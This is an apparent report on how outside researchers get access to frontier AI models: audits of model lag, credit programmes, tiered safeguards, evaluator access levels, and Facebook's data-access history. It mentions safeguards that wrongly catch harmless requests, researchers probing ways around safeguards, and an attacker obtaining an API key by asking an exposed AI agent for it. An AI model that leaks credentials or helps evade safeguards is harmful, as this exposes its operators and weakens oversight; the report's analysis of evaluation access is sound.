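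So the typical gap may well be smaller than 10 points. But under all of these assumptions it was positive and grew, by 1.8 to 6 points a year depending on the assumed delay. It also grew when measured on two other capability scales.

### Older models, weaker siblings and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways in which a paper can misrepresent what current AI can do. One is temporal lag, where better models had already come out by the time of the test. In 2025, the strongest model a paper tested was still most often GPT-4o or GPT-4.

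Tier lag means that researchers tested a weaker model when the same company already sold a stronger sibling of about the same age, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Among the 4,014 papers with such a sibling, the median difference was 12.63 points. That figure is sensitive to release dates. The audit counts models as siblings if they were released no more than 90 days apart, and 2,588 of the papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose recorded dates are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which differs by one day, lowers the median to 8.54. The difference is always positive because the audit includes only papers for which a stronger sibling existed.

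The remaining problem is that papers omit settings, such as whether the model reasoned at length before it answered. Of the 1,044 papers on models that can do this, 2.2% state in the abstract whether reasoning was on. The figure for full texts is 21.2%, but only 36 of 3,052 full texts reported every setting that applied. To show how much settings could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor pieced together a series of results on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, using published scores. The series falls in nine steps from 80.8% for a well-equipped Claude Opus 4.6 to 9.9% for a much weaker setup. Most of the steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also involve a change of model, so the series is only an illustration.

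These problems would do less harm if authors limited their conclusions to the model they tested, but 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general. In the audit, papers with negative conclusions were no further behind than papers with positive ones, so it does not support the idea that reports of AI failing come mostly from people testing old models.

### Whether price explains the gap

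Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure why researchers chose their models, so their audit does not show that academics test old models because they cannot afford new ones. They name publication delay and limited access as other possible causes.

Some researchers say that price determined which models they tested. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can judge which software vulnerabilities need urgent attention. The researchers chose four cheaper models and left out GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro because of "prohibitive cost constraints". The cost was partly a result of their design, which used twelve prompting techniques, three imagined organisations and three repeats for each of 384 vulnerabilities. That came to 41,472 queries per model, whereas a single prompting technique would have needed 3,456. By the time the paper appeared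 in October 2025, newer models had overtaken the premium ones as well, so a larger budget would not have made it current.

Price also influenced which AI model Gringras and Salahshoor used to read the papers. They switched from GPT-5.4 mini to DeepSeek V4 Flash partly because DeepSeek cost about 7% as much per token.

A small budget can also reduce the number of trials without affecting the choice of model. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tested three frontier models from June 2025, but limited institutional resources, API errors and cut-off replies left some methods with fewer than 300 trials. Someone auditing only the model names would consider the study up to date and miss the loss of precision.

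Other papers suggest that price does not always determine which models researchers test. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a test of AI as a reviewer of scientific papers, required its twelve models to accept a whole conference paper and be available through a stable API, and the set had to include both flagship and smaller versions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, appeared in August 2026 and covers nine models, eight of which were released between December 2025 and April 2026. Researchers can therefore publish on recent models within months. But this test limits each reply to 8,192 tokens, which makes it far cheaper than a long agent rollout.

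Another reason to doubt that price explains much of the temporal lag is that old models are seldom a bargain, since a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. A researcher in 2025 who only wanted to save money would usually have done better with a new small model than with GPT-3.5. Price more plausibly explains tier lag, because the weaker model in a family is cheaper.

The median gap was 12.63 points for journal papers and 2.91 for papers on the preprint server arXiv, so publication delay seems to be a strong alternative explanation for the gap. However, the audit assumes that 180 days passed between testing and publication for both groups. If journals take longer than that, the assumed test dates are too late and the audit overstates the journal gap. Authors who post preprints may also differ from journal authors in field and funding.

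Habit is harder to see in the data. A team may keep using a model because its software already works with it, because earlier papers used it, or because an ethics committee approved it. Access can also limit the choice of model even when money doesn't, for instance if a hospital lets researchers send patient records to only one company.

### What medical trials add

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) tried to separate the effect of publication delay from that of researchers' choice of models. They examined 11,628 records in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and measured the age, at publication, of the newest model each study named. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. This agrees with the trend in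 *Frontier Lag* but does not replicate it, because it measures the models' age rather than their ability.

Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tested the oldest models. Their median lag was seven quarters, compared with one for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. About 62% of the trials involved a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other designs.

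Their method weakens this conclusion, and delay may account for much of what the paper attributes to choice. When a study names only a family, such as GPT-4, they assume that the researchers used its latest release at the time of publication. A trial that tested an early GPT-4 and took two years to publish would therefore appear almost current. Slow trials are also more likely to end up with a discontinued model, because developers have had more time to discontinue it. The comparison within updated families also rests on only 22 trials.

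### How to separate the causes

Better records would settle part of the question. Suppose a team chooses its model on date $c$ and publishes on date $p$. Let $F(t)$ be the score of the best model on sale on date $t$, $A(t)$ the score of the best one the team could afford and had permission to use, and $m$ the score of the one it tested. Then the gap at publication is

$$F(p) - m = \underbrace{[F(p)-F(c)]}_{\text{delay}} + \underbrace{[F(c)-A(c)]}_{\text{price and access}} + \underbrace{[A(c)-m]}_{\text{habit and other reasons}}$$

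Gringras and Salahshoor planned to replace the best model with the best affordable one, defined as costing no more than ten times as much as the cheapest basic model on the same date, and see whether the gap remained. They did not run this test because they lacked past prices for each model. They also dropped authors' affiliations from their analysis. Those affiliations might have shown whether better-funded institutions test newer models.

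Even with past prices, $A(c)$ would be hard to estimate, because what a team can afford depends on how many queries it thinks it needs. A credit programme with more qualified applicants than money could avoid this problem by choosing among them by lottery and asking all of them to record when and why they picked their models. If the winners tested stronger models than the losers, price had limited which models teams chose. If the winners ran more trials on the same models, money had limited their precision. If the two groups did not differ, delay or habit would be the better explanation. Gringras and Salahshoor recommend that research funders pay for API access, and a lottery would show whether this works before funders commit to it widely.

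### Designing a test and being able to run it

Even papers on outdated models come only from people who could test some model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues traced 3,055 of their medical publication records to the United States, 2,040 to China and only 43 to the whole of sub-Saharan Africa. These counts reflect research funding and the number of universities as well as access to models, so they cannot show what prevents people from testing models.

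Adan and colleagues examined what African evaluators control, using a framework with four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power is control over a test's design and the means to run it. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get those means, and for how long. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform. Independence is whether evaluators can choose a target, run the test, publish the result and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

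An evaluator may have both kinds of control, only one of them or neither, which gives four combinations:

| | Evaluator controls the means | Someone else controls the means |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence (Sunbird AI, Uganda) | Dependent innovation (AfroBench) |
| **Someone else designs the test** | Execution without design (EU AI Office) | Extractive collaboration (Barcelona ultrasound study) |

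Evaluators can have more or less control over a test's design. One evaluator may write tasks or add a language while somebody else decides what counts as harm and how to score the answers.

Adan and colleagues screened more than 200 sources and kept twelve African projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They classed four of them as extractive collaboration. In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, and researchers in Spain did the design and analysis. The model ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so computing power was not the obstacle.

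Five projects counted as dependent innovation, including two critiques or reviews that didn't involve running any models. Another of the five, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages and relied on temporary credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI. Its makers also released a smaller version that is cheaper to run. The team behind IrokoBench, a set of tests translated into 17 African languages, had to combine support from five short-term sources.

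The other three were classed as having constrained independence, and two of them had the highest level of independence in the sample. Sunbird AI studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time. The South African SAfriSenti project measured sentiment in tweets using university computers and some paid cloud services. Both projects needed little money, but they did not test closed frontier models. The projects that did, such as AfroBench and IrokoBench, were at best partly independent. A university in a rich country that relied on a developer's credits would face a similar limit, so these cases show a general dependence on developers as well as a regional one.

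### The joint exercises of the AI safety institutes

Adan and colleagues tested whether wealthy governments share control more evenly when they work together, as they should if scarcity in Africa were the whole explanation. They examined the three joint exercises that the international network of AI safety institutes has published.

In the November 2024 pilot, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. In February 2025, the network tested models in ten languages and on cybersecurity. Singapore ran the main language tests on its own platform, Japan co-led the language work and ran further tests, and Britain led the cybersecurity work. In July 2025, Singapore and Britain led the exercise on agents. The leading institutes also ran the models in each exercise. For each institute, the table counts only the exercises in which it has a recorded role.

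| Institutes | Ran models | Led | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | none | 2 of 2 |
| Japan, United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | none | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | none | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | none | none |
| Kenya | none | none | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | none | none | none |

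Canada's position shows that national income does not explain everything. Still, of the four institutes that added substantial new material to the exercise on agents without being leaders, only Kenya's had no record of running a model. Getting the developers' permission can't have been the main barrier in the pilot or the language tests, because anyone could download the weights of the models used there. An institute needed computing power, a working platform and a role in the exercise that included using them.

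Leaving the scoring to others can affect the results. In the exercise on agents, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers 15–41% of the time, depending on the grading model, and mostly did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute taking part, and Kenya had no control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to catch such errors had the least say over the graders. But having a say over a test evidently doesn't guarantee that it works in one's own language. Japan co-led the February exercise, and the automated grader still did worst in Japanese, at 18.9%.

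This evidence is limited because it all comes from published documents. "None recorded" means only that a report does not mention an institute running models. The leading institutes' work may get fuller coverage, and the pilot report names no other institutes, so it could hardly have shown another one running models. The documents also cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models and could not, or agreed to a division of labour that suited them. Three researchers coded each African project separately and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not publish how often they had disagreed. They plan interviews, which should help explain motives. A more direct check would be to ask each institute to repeat one of its own tasks on a newly released model, without help from the leaders, and see which of them could.

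## Programme documents: the terms on which researchers get models

Researchers who cannot pay for model use can ask a developer to donate it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the terms of several donation programmes. The terms cover who may apply, what successful applicants receive and how long it lasts, but not how many applicants the companies reject or why. Most of the large offers from 2026 are for scientists who want to use AI in their own research. People who want to test AI have fewer programmes to choose from and, at OpenAI at least, much smaller grants.

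### Programmes for studying AI

Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 of API credits to study the risks and responsible deployment of AI. Suggested topics include fairness, misuse of the API, resistance to adversarial inputs, and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals people want it to). According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to an academic institution, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, in a country where OpenAI offers its API. The credits work on any publicly available model and expire after 12 months, with no extensions. Researchers who move to another university cannot transfer their credits, but they can apply again.

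OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and then takes four to six weeks to issue the credits, so someone who just misses a review may wait about four months. The delay does little harm to a study of methods, but it can rule out a timely test of a new release. At HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout, $1,000 in credits buys about 540 rollouts, and it would have covered only a third of HAL's most expensive pass through a single benchmark.

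Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program focuses more narrowly on safety. It gives free credits for Anthropic's standard models, but not its non-public or experimental ones, to people working on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. In 2024 Anthropic asked alignment researchers to email it and promised to contact them within a few business days. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* later described a monthly review and thousands of applications each month. The company no longer replies to each applicant individually.

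Under the published terms of both programmes, the developer decides which research deserves support. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warned that this lets companies favour work that fits their own priorities or threatens their business less. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described researchers who had to choose between waiting for unresponsive programmes and risking their accounts by going ahead without approval. Only records of rejected applications could show how developers use this power.

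Developers also fund outside researchers through fellowships. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) compares OpenAI's new fellowship with Anthropic's, which provides money, mentoring and computing. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Anthropic's programme is a substantial source of public safety research, but its fellows investigate questions that Anthropic prioritizes, so their work is not strictly independent evaluation.

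### Programmes for using AI in science

In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised them frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and let each invite four collaborators. By late November OpenAI had changed the offer, and *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* now gives successful applicants three seats on Plus, a standard paid subscription, for up to 12 months. The seats are for the applicant and two collaborators, who can now come from another university. People with earlier awards keep their old terms.

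Applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science or engineering, and must have published in their field within three years. A legal scholar who wanted to test the model's advice might not qualify. A chat subscription is also poorly suited to most evaluations, which need an API to send thousands of prompts automatically. OpenAI reserves the right to study how participants use ChatGPT, which may deter evaluators who want to keep their test questions secret.

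In August, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats under its *Claude Team plan for scientists*. The head of a lab at a university or nonprofit institute can get up to 25 seats for a year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which allow more use, cost $15 a month. Labs that renew pay the price in effect at that time.

The seats also come with API credits, worth $20 a month for a standard seat and $100 for a premium one, up to $500 a month per group. Twenty-five free seats reach that limit, so a large computer science lab could get $6,000 of API use a year without paying anything. That is six times the maximum grant from OpenAI's programme for studying AI's risks. Monthly credits would suit a series of small tests better than one large test.

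For bigger projects, Anthropic offers up to $50,000 of credits through its AI for Science programme. Its earlier terms, which set the maximum at $20,000 over six months, show that the programme fits safety testing poorly. They offer only standard models and no exemption for researchers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic reserves access to unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Anthropic also screens each project for biological risks, and its selection decisions are final.

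Google seems to have no close equivalent. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined 15 ways for academics to get frontier AI or the computing to run it, and none of the six developer-run programmes that met its criteria was Google's. It excluded Google Cloud Research Credits because the page did not explicitly mention AI. Stanford HAI does give out Google Cloud credits, and Campus Technology reports that Google places students and fellows on its research teams for several months at a time.

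The United States also has a public programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. Lavinda classifies the pilot's awards as computing. Researchers can use computing to run a model whose weights anyone can download and to study its internal workings, but computing alone does not give them access to a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

| Programme | Purpose | Who qualifies | Award | Duration and renewal |
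|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Studying AI and its risks | Members of research institutions and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 of API credits | 12 months; new application needed |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment | Researchers on topics Anthropic considers high priority | API credits for standard models | None stated |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Using AI in research | Published faculty and postdoctoral researchers in listed fields | Three Plus seats | Up to 12 months |
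| Claude Team plan for scientists | Using AI in research | Lab heads at universities and nonprofit institutes | 1–25 free or $15 seats | 12 months, then the current price |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Using AI in research | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 of API credits | Six months under earlier terms |
| NAIRR pilot | Research computing | Academic or nonprofit researchers | Computing | None stated |

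### From an award to permitted use

A researcher who receives an award may still need their university to approve the tool before starting work. Lavinda studied this approval step by coding the public terms of ten programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. Developers ran six of the programmes, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three.

Lavinda found three hidden requirements in total that only an institution could meet, though she had expected many. The terms were less complete about what happens after an award. Six programmes gave no duration, and seven reported no measure of use or results. The terms of eight or nine programmes, depending on the coder, did not establish that the recipient could begin the intended work without further action by the institution. Most of these cases were unclear, so the count does not show that researchers at these programmes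 usually meet an obstacle.

The coding used two separate passes, both assisted by AI models. Lavinda measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It was 1 for duration, but only 0.275 for whether recipients could use their award directly, because the passes gave the same answer for just five programmes.

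Most of those disagreements were between labels such as "possible" and "unclear". The two passes differed on only one programme about whether the terms establish any direct path. The same seven programmes were coded in both passes as having no measure of use or results, despite a kappa of 0.492 on the detailed categories. The main counts are therefore more reliable than the low kappas suggest, though both passes used AI assistance and may share the same mistakes.

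The counts also depend on which pages were coded and when. For example, Lavinda found no stated duration for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, but OpenAI has since published one.

Lavinda also described in detail the case of a 25-seat research workspace that Lavinda had won at a US university. The university required staff to consult its IT service before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data and received an automatic ticket, but had no substantive reply after 18 days or by the time the paper came out. This single case, reported by the person who was waiting, shows that such delays happen but not how common they are. By contrast, the IT service at the University of Rhode Island advertised Anthropic's offer to its researchers, though that doesn't mean every use there was approved in advance.

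Delays can use up part of the free period, because Anthropic counts the 12 months from sign-up. It may also end the discount if a group is inactive for 90 days, so a lab whose university takes longer than that to decide could lose its seats before using them.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Everyone in these programmes gets the version of a model that the developer considers safe for the public, while some customers get a less restricted one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so access to Mythos depends on Anthropic's approval, not on paying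 more.

The arrangement began in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's answers) to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they affected under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the safeguards lifted only in some areas.

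Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now provides two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, whose members can get adjusted safeguards. Lavinda found that life-science approvals last a year, or about six months for high-risk work. OpenAI is building a similar programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. A small academic group without a service agreement could not join on its own.

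These programmes select people who want to do useful work with a less restricted model. Evaluators who want to find out how much damage the model could do have a different purpose. Some of them would qualify anyway, for example because they also defend computer networks, but the programmes do not promise access for independent tests.

### What the public version hides

Suppose an evaluator gives Fable a set of hacking tasks, and the safeguards pass a share $r$ of them to the weaker model. If $s_F$ is the success rate of the stronger model and $s_O$ that of the weaker one, and the safeguards pick tasks regardless of difficulty, then

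$$\text{measured score} = (1-r)\,s_F + r\,s_O$$

With success rates of 80% for the stronger model and 30% for the weaker one, and 60% of tasks passed on to the weaker one, the measured score is 50%. That is what a member of the public can get from the product. It is 30 points below what the stronger model can do for someone with Mythos, or for someone who steals the model and runs it without safeguards.

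The evaluator could exclude every task that went to the weaker model, if the company discloses when this happens. IntuitionLabs (2026), a technology vendor, advises researchers using Fable 5.1 to record each such switch, along with the exact model name and the time. But the safeguards treated the remaining tasks as harmless, so the evaluator would learn little from them about the dangerous ones.

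The problem is worse for agents, which make many requests in each rollout. If every step had an independent 1% chance of going to the weaker model, $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of 100-step rollouts would include at least one switch. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is an average over all users, most of whom are not trying to break into computers, so an evaluator of cyber skills should expect a much higher rate.

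Researchers with only the public version also cannot measure how much protection the safeguards provide, because that requires both versions. They can still measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work. They can also look for ways around the safeguards, but they risk losing their accounts if they do.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic went further than tiered access. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause protects the public from models whose safeguards are not ready, but it also prevents outsiders with ordinary accounts from testing any new model that Anthropic uses internally or gives to selected partners in the meantime. The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor would not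 detect this loss of access, because it compares the models in published papers with the best ones available. If developers stop releasing their strongest models, academics will seem to catch up with the frontier while knowing less about it.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues tried to make the term concrete by separating access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They combined the first two into three levels and matched each level to a standard in the Code.

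| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with significant gains in capability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results | "More innovative" processes |

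The information a developer shares with evaluators can include training data, the results of its own tests and details of its safeguards. Evaluators can use it to check the developer's claims and look for risks that its staff missed. They may otherwise spend much of a short test rediscovering what the developer already knew.

Even the lowest level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, black-box access, goes beyond what the credit programmes offer. It happens before release and can include a version of the model that never refuses, with its safety filters switched off. They treat testing only the product on sale as a separate, weaker arrangement, because safeguards can hide the model's full abilities and limits on the number of requests can make the results too imprecise. A researcher with $1,000 of OpenAI credits or a lab with 25 free Claude seats has this weaker kind of access.

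Matching the levels to the Code is the paper's interpretation, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change. A single scale of access levels may also suit some research poorly. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, found that lack of access often limited research, but that the access researchers needed varied greatly between fields. A study of a model's internal workings needs white-box access and perhaps only a few prompts, while a study of rare behaviour may need 30,000 rollouts but only the outputs. The levels do not specify a budget, so an evaluator could have AL3 access and still run out of credits.

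### The developers' reasons

Misuse is the best reason to restrict the most capable models, but Anthropic already trusts selected cyberdefenders with Mythos, so it evidently thinks vetting can make this risk acceptable. It could vet evaluators in the same way. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Outsiders cannot check such tests properly if they never see the model without its safeguards.

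Developers also fear that competitors will copy their models. This is a reason to guard log-probabilities and internal workings, but a weak reason to deny someone ordinary credits, because a competitor can already buy the same answers. For deeper access, Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and an interface that lets evaluators run certain analyses without obtaining the model. They acknowledge that some of the more advanced tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use. An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and no interface would prevent that.

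Computing power is scarce, but developers choose how to share it. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million through 2027 to outside scientific research, and 1% of that would pay for 2,500 grants of $1,000. Constantin (2026) argues in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* that OpenAI can afford its giveaway because it has made its models cheaper to run. Demand for safety credits is also high. If Anthropic gave $1,000 to each of 2,000 applicants a month, the credits would be worth $24 million a year at normal prices, though the computing would probably cost Anthropic less, and many applicants would not qualify. So cost can explain why a developer turns people away, but not why its science grants are so much larger than its safety grants. A more likely explanation is that scientists who use a free year productively may become paying customers, and are less likely than evaluators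 to publish something embarrassing about the product.

Deeper access also takes staff time to set up accounts, negotiate terms and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues propose standard procedures and a dedicated contact person for evaluators. These measures would help most when the same few organisations carry out repeated evaluations, and less in a programme with thousands of applicants.

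### When an evaluator is hacked

A more serious objection is that evaluators' own security may fail, as it did when METR's API key was stolen in March 2026. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, through an app written largely by AI. The app was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently disabled the login and left the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked one of the agents for its API key. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for exposed keys.

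METR missed the theft partly because it uses models heavily. Its large evaluations often produce strange error messages, so a few more did not stand out. The arrangements for its free credits were also at fault. The credits generate no bill to attract attention, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on a key that used them.

The stolen key worked only on models that anyone could buy. METR keeps credentials for unreleased models and models without safeguards under stricter security, and the researcher whose machine was compromised had no access to those credentials. The developer therefore lost computing power, but as far as METR and its security consultants could tell, the incident exposed no secrets. This is evidence that separating ordinary from sensitive access can work.

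A second incident gives developers more reason to worry. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing credentials. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive data. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or obtained non-public data.

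METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal systems and added spending alerts where possible. Few university groups could do as much. A developer can reasonably ask for strong security before it hands over an unrestricted model, but the cost will exclude some capable evaluators unless somebody else pays for it or provides a secure place to work.

The same demand makes little sense for small grants on public models, where a spending limit would contain most of the damage. The thieves used $600,000 in three weeks, or about $1,200 an hour, so a $1,000 limit would have stopped them in less than an hour. A researcher with $1,000 of credits already works under such a limit, although it would be too low for METR.

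## Case histories: how social platforms opened and closed access to researchers

AI developers' research programmes are too new to show how long such programmes last or what ends them. Social media platforms have a longer record. Facebook and Twitter both gave researchers free access to large amounts of data, and both later withdrew that access or replaced it with narrower access.

### Social Science One

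In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a Cambridge University researcher's personality-quiz app, which collected information about both the people who took the quiz and their friends. Critics wanted outsiders to study Facebook's influence on elections, but the company had just seen the risk of letting an academic collect data about its users.

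In April 2018, Facebook announced that it would share data for academic research while protecting users' privacy. The plan led to Social Science One, co-chaired by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Campus Technology's *Independent Research Commission Makes Facebook Data Available for Academic Study* (2018) describes it as an independent research commission. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2019), King and Persily observed that privacy, trade secrets and political sensitivities often keep company data away from scholars, and they proposed putting a trusted third party between companies and scholars.

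The commission was that third party. Social Science One compared its co-chairs to the editors of a scholarly journal and its other members to the editorial board. Some members signed confidentiality agreements, which came in three levels. Scholars who received data could publish without Facebook's approval. Seven foundations with differing political outlooks paid for the research, and the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American nonprofit, managed the grants. According to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019), an international group of peer reviewers chose the first grantees without input from Facebook.

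Facebook therefore had no say over who took part, who paid them or what they published. But it still controlled the data, which was enough to stall the project. By August 2019, the funders were complaining that the 83 selected scholars had received "only a portion of what they were told they could expect". Reuters' *Researchers studying Facebook's impact on democracy threaten to quit* (2019) reported that this made some of the research impossible. The funders gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the rest. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019) announced that the SSRC would pause its reviews of proposals but pay current grants in full, whether or not the data arrived. Even with that funding, a doctoral student who had planned a thesis around the data could lose a year.

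The deadline did not keep the original project going. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the funders, blamed "technical and legal complexities" and said the project would wind down by the end of 2019 because the foundations would give no further support. That December, Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) acknowledged important progress but said Facebook had still not provided anything close to adequate access.

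Facebook released the main dataset in early 2020, almost two years after its first announcement. The Charles Koch Foundation reports that the dataset covers 38 million web addresses and that producing it required processing about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data. Researchers later found a serious error in the dataset.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from real difficulty and how much from reluctance. An exabyte is a great deal of data, and the Hewlett Foundation noted that Facebook's own researchers had also hoped outsiders would get more. But one person with knowledge of the talks told BuzzFeed News that Facebook had reduced the quality and depth of the data on offer while taking much longer than expected. A company worried about another scandal may cause delays just by letting its lawyers and engineers be careful.

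The commission's design may also have been more elaborate than some research needs. In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) considered the design reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but perhaps unsuitable for other kinds of data. Much research on social media uses only public posts, and Facebook already owned a tool for studying those.

### CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram and measured their engagement. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) recounts that Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded the company in 2011 and that its early clients included CNN and BuzzFeed. Facebook bought it in 2016, made it free and opened it to more news organisations. Tens of thousands of people had access, including many journalists, and they didn't need to know how to program. The article says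 anyone could use it, which is a slight exaggeration, because CrowdTangle had a backlog of applications from researchers.

Giving journalists access made the tool more useful to the public but also caused more trouble for Facebook. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, worked with Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino to set up an automated Twitter account. Every day it listed the American Facebook pages whose link posts had attracted the most engagement. Partisan outlets and right-wing commentators often dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives.

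Facebook objected that engagement is not the same as reach. This was a fair criticism, since a post can draw thousands of comments without most people seeing it, and CrowdTangle could not count views. But Facebook could have added view counts, as it later did in CrowdTangle's replacement.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, disbanded the CrowdTangle team and stopped admitting new users. Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes* (March 2024) reported that Meta would shut the tool on 14 August. More than 170 people and organisations signed a letter asking Meta to keep it running until January 2025, after the US elections. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool", but Meta's decision to disband the team that maintained it probably contributed to its decline.

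Meta also presented the closure of CrowdTangle as part of its effort to comply with European law. The European Commission disagreed and opened formal proceedings in April 2024, partly because it saw no adequate replacement for the tool. Meta responded by adding election dashboards for every EU country to CrowdTangle, which suggests the tool still worked well enough to monitor an election. Meta then closed it on schedule (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*).

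Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* says Meta closed the tool because what it showed was inconvenient. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, but neither price nor technical failure explains the closure well. Meta had owned CrowdTangle for eight years, let people use it for free, and had no duty to keep it open.

### The Meta Content Library

CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts, comments and short videos. Outsiders can search it on a website or query it through an API. When CrowdTangle closed, the main complaint was about who could use the new tool. Engadget cited reports that Meta had given access to only "several hundred" researchers.

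Applicants must now belong to a nonprofit academic institution or to another nonprofit whose main purpose or core activity is scientific or public-interest research. This excludes most newspapers. Even the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom, complained in *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) that it could not be sure whether it qualified.

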